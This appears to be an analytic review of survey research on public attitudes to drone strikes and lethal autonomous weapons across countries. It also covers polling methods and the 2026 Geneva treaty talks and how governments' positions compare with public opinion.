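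When there was disagreement about whether a strike was legal under American law, support for using drones fell by 10 points among Democrats but rose by 7 among Republicans. Because opposite shifts like these partly cancel out, the average effect can be small even when opinion within each party changes more.

Many respondents also knew little about the aircraft. More than half failed to identify the Predator as an armed drone, and 21% thought that the F-16, a piloted fighter, was one. Half believed that drones operate under different rules of engagement from piloted aircraft. The effect of telling people in a survey that a drone strike endangers civilians depends on what they already believe, because this will be more surprising to someone who thinks that drones almost never miss.

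### The same arguments in Italy, Poland and Germany

Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, tried similar arguments on 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022. Respondents read a news story in which al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had tried to bomb one of their country's airliners. Their government was planning to attack the group's bases with paratroopers or with drones. The drone stories came in four versions, three of which added information:

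| Version of the drone story | Added information |
|---|---|
| Drones only | None |
| Soldiers safe | The attack would put none of the country's military personnel at risk |
| Civilian harm | The same, and drone strikes have often killed civilians |
| Doubtful targets | The same, and the targets behave like terrorists but may not be confirmed as such |

Respondents rated the plan from 1 (should definitely not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should). The average was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. Most of the difference came from Poland and the second of two surveys in Italy. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant, so the results there do not support Alparone and colleagues' conclusion that people in all three countries prefer drones.

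The promise that soldiers would be safe raised average support for the attack only to 4.06, an increase that could easily be due to chance, even though people did believe the danger was lower. On another seven-point scale, they rated the likelihood that their own personnel would die at 5.07 for paratroopers, 3.99 for drones, and 3.46 for drones with the promise.

Information about civilian harm had a larger effect. Alparone and colleagues write that it lowered support by more than one point in every sample compared with the version that only promised safety. But they also report a standardised effect of 0.27, and with ratings that typically varied by about 2.1 points, this implies a fall of only

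0.27 × 2.1 ≈ 0.6 points.

The two figures can't both be right. The smaller one seems more likely, because the same calculation reproduces the other results. Doubts about whether the targets were terrorists lowered support by about 0.5 points, though the drop was not significant in the first Italian sample, which was less representative.

A fall of 0.6 points would put a drone strike with a warning about civilians at about 3.5, below the 3.77 for paratroopers. But the paratrooper story did not mention civilian deaths, so this comparison doesn't show whether Europeans would rather send paratroopers once they know the risks. A researcher would have to give the same warning about both kinds of attack to find out.

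Harm to civilians and doubtful targets shifted European opinion in the same direction as opinion among Kreps's American respondents. Alparone and colleagues suggest that soldiers' safety may matter more to Americans because of Vietnam and the wars since, but there is little evidence for this difference. They adapted Walsh and Schulzke's American experiment, in which the story about drones always included the promise that no soldiers would be at risk, so nobody has measured the effect of that promise alone in the United States. The CNAS result shows that Americans choose drones when pilots are in danger, but not that they approve of more attacks.

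### How large the effects are and whether they last

These studies used different scales, but a rough conversion makes them comparable. Suppose that people's views of drone strikes are spread along a bell curve, and that everyone beyond a certain point on it approves. With 52% approval, that point is 0.05 standard deviations below the average view. With 28%, it is 0.58 above, so the information has moved the average view by about

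0.05 + 0.58 = 0.63 standard deviations.

The table applies the same method to the other percentages and uses the standardised effects for Europe.

| What respondents read | Reported change in support | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Americans: strikes may harm civilians or hit people who are not fighters (Good Authority) | −23 to −25 points | −0.60 to −0.66 |
| Americans: other nations develop AI weapons first (Vigers and Lall) | +14 points | +0.35 |
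| Europeans: drone strikes have often killed civilians (Alparone and colleagues) | about −0.6 on a 7-point scale | −0.27 |
| Europeans: the targets may not be terrorists (Alparone and colleagues) | about −0.5 on a 7-point scale | −0.23 |
| Americans: the UN or Human Rights Watch makes a legal criticism (OpenGlobalRights) | −6 to −8 points | −0.15 to −0.20 |
| Europeans: drones instead of paratroopers (Alparone and colleagues) | +0.23 on a 7-point scale | +0.11 |
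| Europeans: no soldiers at risk (Alparone and colleagues) | +0.06 on a 7-point scale | +0.03 |

Doubts about drone strikes affected Americans three or four times as much when the survey itself raised them as when the UN or Human Rights Watch did. People tend to accept statements in a questionnaire but can discount a critic's claims. The European effects may be smaller than those Kreps found because the European survey's story began with an attempt to bomb an airliner, which gave respondents a strong reason to support an attack. The Gallup figure is the least reliable of these because it does not come from a randomised experiment.

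All of these figures describe answers given soon after people read the text. None of the studies reports questioning the same respondents again weeks later, so the effects could fade within days. Horowitz and Maxey argue that the stability of attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction and on whether people care about the weapon's nature or its results. If so, a claim that the weapons save soldiers should have little lasting effect on people who think machines should never kill. Researchers could test this by questioning respondents again some time after they read such a claim.

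Evidence about opposing arguments is also scarce. In Kreps and Wallace's study, different people read the UN's and the Joint Chiefs' arguments, so nobody read both. The closest thing to a debate is a University of Maryland survey reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the summer of 2025, 1,202 Americans judged arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. After judging the arguments, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty, down from 81% in 2024.

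At least 34% of respondents (60 + 74 − 100) must therefore have found an argument against the treaty convincing and still supported it. People can find an argument convincing without changing their minds, which is a reason to be cautious about how persuasive they say a message is. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) explains that the proposal also included a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. An enforced ban would restrain rivals too, so supporting it is consistent with wanting American weapons if other countries build them first.

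The Maryland survey does not describe a control group that gave its opinion without reading the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's view. An experiment could measure such effects by giving one group the news that rivals are building autonomous weapons, another the case for a ban, a third both, and a fourth neither. With 1,200 people in each group, it could measure the difference between any two to within about 4 percentage points. Asking everyone again a month later would show how much of each effect remained, though less precisely, because some respondents would drop out.

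## How national publics differ

In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 adults in 26 countries about lethal autonomous weapons. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing these weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reports that 61% opposed their use in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. The table shows some of the countries. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

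| Country | Support | Oppose | Unsure | Opposed, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% | 13% | 43% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | 18% | 50% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | 18% | 56% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 8% | 65% |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 24% | 68% |
| Britain | 21% | 54% | 25% | 72% |
| Russia | 18% | 59% | 23% | 77% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 14% | 84% |
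| Japan | 14% | 48% | 38% | 77% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 10% | 87% |

Most respondents opposed the weapons in every country except India, Israel, Brazil and Japan. Japan differs from the other three because so many people there had no opinion. Among Japanese respondents with an opinion, opposition was as common as in Russia.

Support in India was 26 points higher than in the United States, a gap far too large to be chance. But in the 22 countries other than India, Israel, Brazil and China, support ranged from 12% to 28%, and Ipsos puts the uncertainty at 5 to 6.5 points either way, so the exact order of those countries means little. South Korea, which faces a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour, was among the most opposed countries and Israel was among the least, so living under military threat doesn't explain the ranking.

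The 61% is an average that gives each of the 26 countries equal weight, so India and China count for only two of them even though they contain more than half of the combined population.

Opponents' reasons also differed by country. Overall, 66% agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line, but the share ranged from 50% in Israel to 85% in France. In Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and Israel, about three-quarters of opponents cited the lack of accountability, more than cited the moral line. Only 17% of Turkish opponents worried about technical failures, compared with 72% in Peru. Two equally opposed publics could therefore react differently to more reliable weapons. The details need some caution because Ipsos printed two different totals for the accountability answer, 54% and 48%.

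### Changes over time

In January 2017 Ipsos had found only 56% opposed. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign that commissioned the 2018 poll, took the increase as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". However, Ipsos did not poll Colombia, Israel or the Netherlands in 2017, and it slightly revised the question afterwards. The extra countries don't explain the rise, since the other 23 also averaged 61% in 2018, but the new wording might. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Such large changes of opinion in two years are unlikely, because few people follow this subject closely. A revised translation or a different mix of panel members could have produced some of these shifts.

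The next poll allows a better comparison. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that in the winter of 2020–21, 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries were opposed and 21% were in favour. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) puts opposition at 62% and describes the survey as identical to the 2018 one, with 26 countries in common. Average opinion had hardly moved since 2018. Opposition rose from 71% to 76% in Sweden and fell from 78% to 73% in Turkey, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*, but both changes are small enough to be chance. Ipsos had also raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74. Older people had been more opposed in 2018, so this should have raised opposition slightly.

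Ipsos polled 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International in September and October 2024. *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (Ipsos, 2024) describes the methods but gives no percentages. Unlike the 2018 poll, the 2024 poll included Norway and Switzerland but not Russia, and covered the development of the weapons as well as their use. A fair comparison between the two would use only the 25 countries in both polls, people under 65, and an identically worded question.

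Other polls can't extend the series because they asked different questions. Human Rights Watch's *europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that 73% of people YouGov polled in ten European countries in 2019 wanted their country to work towards an international ban, but that question was about a treaty rather than about using the weapons. In the 2025 Gallup poll, which Axios also reported, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons. This does not show that support has grown from the 24% Ipsos found in 2018, because Ipsos had asked about using the weapons.

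Wording can matter as much as nationality. In Arai and Matsumoto's 2022 survey, 49% of Japanese respondents said they would use an autonomous weapon in a scenario where it reduced casualties, while 14% of Japanese respondents in the 2018 Ipsos poll supported such weapons in general. This 35-point difference within one country is almost the same as the difference between India and Japan in the Ipsos poll.

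### One experiment in four countries

For *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran the same preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

Information about risk had similar effects on support for autonomous weapons in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague, so the earlier American finding that people respond strongly to the risk of machine error does not seem to be unique to Americans. News of civilian harm from drones also lowered support in all three countries that Alparone and colleagues studied. The centre's summary doesn't include effect sizes or sample sizes, so the effects it describes as similar may still differ moderately.

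The enemy's identity had no significant effect. Rosendorf and his colleagues had suspected that American experiments inflate approval by using terrorists as targets, and this result makes that problem look less serious. But both enemies tested, a terrorist group and an aggressive state, were in the wrong. Sagan and Valentino found that Americans judged soldiers very differently depending on which side had started the war, so an enemy that was defending itself might have made a difference.

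Support was highest in China. This finding is less secure than the one about risk, because it compares levels of support instead of changes in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning a high risk lowers average support from 5 to 4 in China and from 4 to 3 in Germany. The effect is one point in both countries. China's one-point lead could arise because Chinese respondents tend to choose higher numbers whatever their views. That habit would not change the measured effect of risk, because it would raise both Chinese averages equally.

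The results for China were different in the 2018 Ipsos poll. More Chinese than Americans supported autonomous weapons, but more also opposed them, because fewer Chinese were unsure. Among people with an opinion, opposition was nearly the same, at 65% of Chinese and 68% of Americans.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Polls about "killer robots" cover only one use of AI in war. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about six. Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not, and the human role shrinks from left to right:

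| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt communications |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |

Fully autonomous lethal force got the lowest rating in every country. These are the averages for three of the six uses:

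| Country | Satellite images | Attack options | Autonomous lethal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The countries differ little on satellite images and much more on autonomous lethal force. Finland and Taiwan both have a much larger neighbour that they regard as a threat, yet Taiwan rated autonomous lethal force higher than any other country did, and Finland's rating was the third lowest.

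All but one of the 54 averages are above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. The exception is Britain's 3.89 for autonomous lethal force, though the sample is too small to distinguish this from 4. Jungherr and colleagues write that every average is above the midpoint, which they mistakenly give as 3.5, but elsewhere they describe the British figure as below it.

Both publics are divided over autonomous lethal force, with many people at each end of the 1-to-7 scale, so an average near 4 doesn't mean that most people are lukewarm. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.94 in Britain and 1.97 in the United States, close to the 2.0 expected if people had picked numbers at random.

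The ratings also look high compared with the Ipsos polls. In Spain, where 65% opposed lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, the average rating was 4.87. This is probably partly because the item describes an "AI-controlled defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield". Some respondents may have pictured a battery that shoots down missiles, and the wording does not suggest that civilians might be nearby. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon is more central to the debate.

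Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Anyone who applied this principle literally would have given the autonomous system a rating of 1. People may make an exception for defence, or they may agree with the principle without applying it to the next question.

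### How much of the variation lies between countries

Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into one index and divided its variance, the square of the standard deviation, into two parts. The variance between countries was 0.079 and the variance among people within a country was 1.57. The share that lies between countries is therefore

0.079 / (0.079 + 1.57) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. The averages for autonomous lethal force differ more, but so do individual answers, and the same calculation for that item alone also gives about 5%.

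China and Britain were furthest apart on the index, with averages of 5.39 and 4.61. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen British respondent would still be more supportive than a randomly chosen Chinese one about a third of the time.

Some gaps between countries are large, even though nationality accounts for only 5% of the total variance. Taiwan's average for autonomous lethal force is 1.17 points above Britain's, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than any wording or argument effect in the previous section's table. The 5% applies only to these nine countries, and India, which stood out in the Ipsos polls, was not among them.

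### Optimism about AI and willingness to use force

The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI would benefit society, for example by promoting economic growth or helping governments manage crises. Each extra point of optimism on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six military uses. Hawkishness, measured by questions such as whether war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests, came second, at 0.17 points.

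Principled opposition to autonomous weapons made no difference to the overall index, but it mattered for autonomous lethal force. A one-standard-deviation increase in principled opposition went with a rating 0.17 points lower, while the same increase in optimism about AI went with one 0.74 points higher. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge most military AI as they judge AI in general, and that moral opposition is concentrated on machines that kill by themselves.

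Differences in such attitudes account for about half of the variance between countries. China and Britain illustrate this. Chinese respondents scored 5.24 for optimism about AI and British respondents 4.37, so optimism alone would predict a difference of

(5.24 − 4.37) × 0.45 ≈ 0.39 points,

which is half of the 0.78 points between them on the index. On this evidence, much of what looks like a national view of military AI is a view of AI.

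However, the survey did not randomly assign any of these attitudes, and two results suggest another influence. People who saw more risks in AI were more supportive, and so were people with more confidence in international rules. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases. To explain the first result, they suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before its enemies do, or may simply consider AI important.

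Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This habit would make support for military AI rise with optimism, perceived risk and confidence in international rules. It could also hide a negative effect of principled opposition. The hawkishness scale is less vulnerable because it includes a statement that military force is never justified, which hawks should reject. Reversing some statements in the other scales would show how much of the 0.45 is due to this habit.

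Relations with particular countries mattered less. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, but the difference between complete trust and no trust corresponded to only about 0.3 points.

### The stories people draw on

Why Indians are more favourable than Japanese or French people is a question that ratings alone can't answer. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, looked for part of the answer in films, books and games. In December 2022 and January 2023, YouGov asked about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States about four kinds of story:

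- "Dominance": AI produces smarter weapons that attack and protect.
- "Uprising": a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its makers.
- "Alienation": machines raise doubts about what it means to be human.
- "Gratification": AI serves as a companion or guardian.

Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one most respondents said had influenced them. This is not very surprising, since smarter weapons are also in the news. Uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

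The four publics differed more in the answers they wrote in their own words. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named popular works, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*. Some of these films show machines turning on people, yet Indians were the most hopeful of the four groups, and several wrote that AI would help the army protect them. Japanese respondents mentioned anime, their country's pacifist constitution and their opposition to all war. Japan is famous for its friendly fictional robots, but this familiarity didn't make its public more favorable to armed ones. French respondents feared losing control of the technology. Americans often worried about malfunctions or about bad people using it.

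Bode and colleagues infer that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than people assume, because many respondents feared human malice more than rebellious machines. That would also limit the "Terminator Bias" that Millar and Moon described.

The study can't show that stories cause attitudes, and the researchers don't claim it does. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and those who already fear AI may remember frightening films best. When asked how popular culture had affected their views on regulation, 76% of Japanese, 58% of French, 50% of Indian and 42% of American respondents said they didn't know. Another 15% of the Indian answers were unusable, some of them apparently copied from websites or generated with AI. YouGov also conducted the Indian survey in English, which most Indians don't speak well enough to answer such questions. The hopeful Indian answers therefore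 come from a small and privileged part of the population.

### Panels, translation and missing answers

The Ipsos polls have a similar problem because they recruit respondents from opt-in online panels. In countries where most people are online, Ipsos treats its samples as representative of the age groups covered. In 2018 it warned that respondents in ten of the 26 countries, including India, China, Brazil, Russia and Turkey, were richer and better connected than the general population. The 50% support in India was measured among 576 such respondents. If affluent Indians are more optimistic about technology than poorer ones, the gap between India and the rest of the world is smaller than it looks.

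Jungherr and colleagues surveyed only internet users. Translators put the German questionnaire first into English and then into the other languages, and linguists who had not taken part checked the results, but some differences in wording remained. In one item, the English version has AI suggesting "attack options", while the Italian version has it suggesting targets to attack. In English, the autonomous system destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The wording used in mainland China is closer to "without needing human intervention", which sounds more like an advantage. The mainland Chinese version also omits "never" from the statement that military force is never justified. Any of these differences could shift an average by a few tenths of a point, which is as large as the gap between many of the countries.

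Other items were translated correctly but suit some countries better than others. For example, one measure of optimism is whether respondents think AI helps parties communicate with voters, which is a strange question to ask in a one-party state.

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether the scale works the same way in each country, so that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. The answers failed this test when all six uses were on one scale, and only just passed when lethal and non-lethal uses were on separate scales. The researchers advise readers to treat the country averages as approximate. The test can detect that Italians rate one item unusually high compared with the others, but it cannot distinguish a national tendency to rate every item higher from a more favourable attitude.

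Missing answers also distort the averages. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China and 7.2% in Taiwan. These respondents were more often opposed to autonomous weapons on principle and less optimistic about AI. The averages in the table exclude them, which probably makes France look more favourable than it is. For example, about one-third of French respondents gave no rating for autonomous lethal force. If their ratings would have averaged 3.5, including them would lower the French figure from 4.42 to about 4.1. For their main analysis, the researchers estimated the missing ratings from those of people who had given similar answers elsewhere, which reduces the distortion if the two groups think alike.

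The caution of Japanese respondents does not extend to East Asia as a whole. In the nine-country survey, Chinese and Taiwanese respondents were the least likely to say that they could not judge. This weakens one possible explanation for the Japanese caution, which is that East Asians avoid extreme answers, as research cited by Bode and colleagues suggests.

### Candour in China

Support was highest in China in both the four-country experiment and, on the six-use index, the nine-country survey. Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise their own armed forces to a stranger, even anonymously. Officials can also influence which questions respondents are asked, perhaps by approving only surveys they consider harmless. Bode and colleagues planned to include China and Russia, but YouGov did not get legal approval from the authorities in either country.

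Chinese respondents were still less accepting of autonomous lethal force, rating it about half a point lower than the other five uses, and 60% of Chinese respondents in the 2018 Ipsos poll opposed autonomous weapons. Chinese respondents' trust in their own country to behave responsibly in the world averaged 6.17 out of 7, compared with 4.64 among Americans. The high Chinese average could reflect national pride, caution in answering, or both.

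Some survey methods protect respondents better, such as the list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The army should never use weapons that choose their own targets." If the two groups agreed with an average of 2.1 and 2.6 statements, about 50% would agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody would have revealed a personal view. Researchers could then ask a third group directly to see how much people hold back. The harmless statements add a lot of random variation, so the method needs large samples, which online panels in China could supply.

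### Publics missing from the data

The nine-country survey left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, several of which make or use such weapons. The Ipsos polls covered some of these, but the 2018 poll included only one African country, South Africa, and no Arab country. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* lists Saudi Arabia among the countries in the 2017 poll. Neither Ipsos in 2018 nor Jungherr and colleagues surveyed anyone in Ukraine or Iran, or in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia or Afghanistan, where American drones have killed people.

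Surveys are difficult but possible during war. Lyall and his colleagues questioned men in Afghan villages under Taliban control, and Shah interviewed residents of North Waziristan about American drones. The researchers did not ask about weapons that choose their own targets. People in a country under attack might welcome such weapons because they need every means of defence, or fear them because the enemy has them too.

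Answers from nearby countries such as Finland or Poland reveal little about what Ukrainians think, because opinion can differ widely even within one country. Most of the people Shah interviewed in Pakistan, who lived where the drones flew, endorsed them, while Pakistanis elsewhere were overwhelmingly hostile.

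## What double standards mean for international rules on military AI

Governments write the rules of war and decide whether to obey them, so the public's double standards matter for these rules only if officials respond to public opinion or react to strikes as the public does.

### Does public opinion reach the people who decide?

In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, Schwartz (2024) cites an experiment on members of the British Parliament, by the political scientists Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia, as evidence that policymakers respond to public opinion. He also cites Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments on elites and the public. In more than 98% of them, the treatment shifted both groups in the same direction, so a detail that lowered support among the public almost always lowered it among elites too.

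Officials may still react much less strongly than voters, however, since a ten-point effect and a one-point effect have the same sign. Kertzer's result also shows that officials resemble voters, without showing that voters influence them. A minister who dislikes civilian deaths for the same reasons as voters would behave the same way without any polls.

Public opinion can also fail to restrain a leader when most people would have preferred something else. In one of Schwartz's experiments, about 900 Americans read about a war with Iran in which the United States or Israel was considering a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to force Iran to surrender. The strike would kill about 100,000 civilians. If the United States launched it, 53.7% would approve, but only 40.1% preferred it to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to withdrawing. Schwartz thinks leaders care more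 about whether the public would approve of a strike afterward than about what it would have chosen beforehand. If he is right, surveys that ask people to choose between weapons overstate how much the public would restrain a government. For example, most Americans chose a human pilot over an equally accurate autonomous drone, but many of them might accept the drone once their government had used it.

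Leaders act on what they believe the public thinks, and they may be wrong. In 1950 the American policy document NSC 68 predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. Schwartz's results suggest that publics are more forgiving of their allies than NSC 68 predicted. He points out that an official who expects outrage in allied countries may hold back anyway, and that accurate polling could remove that restraint.

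### Friends and enemies

Schwartz ran four survey experiments in 2021, three in the United States and one in India, to test whether people judge the same attack differently depending on whether a friend or an enemy carries it out. In the first, about 800 Americans read a news story about a nuclear strike on an underground laboratory where Islamic State was making atomic weapons. The strike unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. Schwartz randomly varied which country launched the strike. He reports the American and French figures directly, and the others are calculated from the differences he gives.

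| Country that launched the strike | Approved | Thought it ethical |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| France | 54.3% | 49.1% |
| Pakistan | 43.6% | 38.0% |
| Russia | 39.7% | 37.4% |

Americans approved of the French strike as much as their own. Indians who read a similar story also approved of an American strike about as much as their own (54.5% and 55.7%), but significantly fewer approved of a Pakistani one. In the Iranian scenario, 48.9% of Americans would approve of an Israeli strike, 4.8 points fewer than would approve of an American one.

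None of these three gaps between the respondents' own country and its friend is statistically significant, but each experiment could have missed a gap of several points. Averaging the three, with more weight on the larger sample, puts the respondents' own country about 2.7 points ahead, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 7.4 points. Any favouritism towards one's own country over a friend is therefore probably smaller than the 10 to 15 points that separated both from Russia and Pakistan.

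Schwartz explains this with a theory that people see violence as virtuous when it protects a relationship or a group they belong to, which may include allies. But before running the experiments, he recorded the opposite prediction, that people would judge allies more harshly than their own country. He adopted the present hypothesis afterwards, so it needs a new test. As in the earlier experiments that named the attacker, some of the gap may also come from respondents' assumptions about each country, for example that Russia had a hidden motive.

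### Do publics reward others for obeying the law?

A country that breaks the law of war may lose support abroad as well as at home. Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, tested this in 2019 on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, France and Britain. Respondents read about a foreign government fighting an armed opposition group, then read reports that each side had been "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight. The table shows average approval of each side's conduct, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

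| Respondents | Government violates | Government complies | Opposition violates | Opposition complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Britain | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Obeying the law raised approval in all three countries, most in Britain and least in France. Respondents applied this standard to governments and rebels alike, and their view of one side did not depend on whether the other side obeyed the law. This is encouraging for international rules, because if the public excused violations whenever the enemy also committed them, it would stop enforcing a rule as soon as one side broke it.

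Compliance also affected what people wanted their own government to do. On a seven-point scale from sanctions to foreign aid, where 4 meant doing nothing, British support for helping the foreign government rose from about 4.2 to 5.0 if it obeyed the law. Fewer people would send troops. American support for intervening on the rebels' side rose from about 8.5% to 16% if the rebels complied, while the foreign government's compliance did not significantly change support for intervening on its side.

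In March 2024 Lupu and Wallace ran a test with 549 Americans and found that a foreign government's compliance with the law in a war increased their approval of it more when the war had a large effect on American interests. Compliance raised approval from about 0.35 to 0.55 in that case, and from about 0.43 to 0.53 when the war had little effect on those interests.

But the foreign government in these experiments was unnamed, and respondents were not told whether it was a friend or an enemy of their own country. Lupu and Wallace say the influence of alliances still needs study. Schwartz named the countries but did not tell respondents whether a strike was legal. An experiment that varied both the country and the legality of the strike would show whether a friend loses as much approval as a rival for breaking the law. Lupu and Wallace also told respondents clearly who had obeyed the law, and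 they warn that people who respond to accurate reports may respond to false ones too.

### The talks in Geneva

An attempt to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons failed in November 2026. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons. Its task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a few days later at a preparatory meeting (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report describes what a lethal autonomous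 weapon is, confirms that the existing law of war applies to it, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures for reducing risk and keeping people accountable.

Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. Panama regretted that the report no longer included ethical considerations or guidance on applying human control in practice.

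The Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, although Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

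Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), he describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 on Saturday morning. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but the specific objections he reports from that night are Russian.

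The expert group has a two-year mandate for 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes a minimal result. The Swiss view has some merit because the group must now produce a whole instrument instead of a set of elements, but any state can still prevent that instrument from becoming binding.

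#### What governments wanted and why

Russia argued at the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States wanted experts to spend more time on how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. In November, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions, according to Jurist. India wanted further deliberation, arguing that states face different security threats and that rules should not stigmatise new technology.

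Austria replied that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa thought that after more than ten years, it would be hard to justify more talks without negotiation. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine it with non-binding parts. France could accept negotiations but was prepared to compromise to reach consensus.

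These positions do not match public opinion well. The table compares some of them with the share of people in each country who opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll.

| Country | Public opposed in 2018 | Government's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% | Continue talks that include all major states |
| China | 60% | A mandate that everyone accepts |
| Russia | 59% | No new restrictions |
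| Britain | 54% | A new mandate that preserves consensus |
| United States | 52% | More expert work on existing law |
| Japan | 48% | Continue talks towards rules by consensus |
| Brazil | 46% | A binding protocol |
| India | 37% | More deliberation |

Of these eight governments, only Brazil's helped lead the push for a protocol, though its public was the second least opposed to autonomous weapons. South Korea's public was the most opposed, yet its government asked for further discussion. A comparison of eight countries using an old poll can't establish that public opinion has no effect. But other influences, such as alliances and arms industries, probably matter more, since few voters choose a government for its policy on autonomous weapons.

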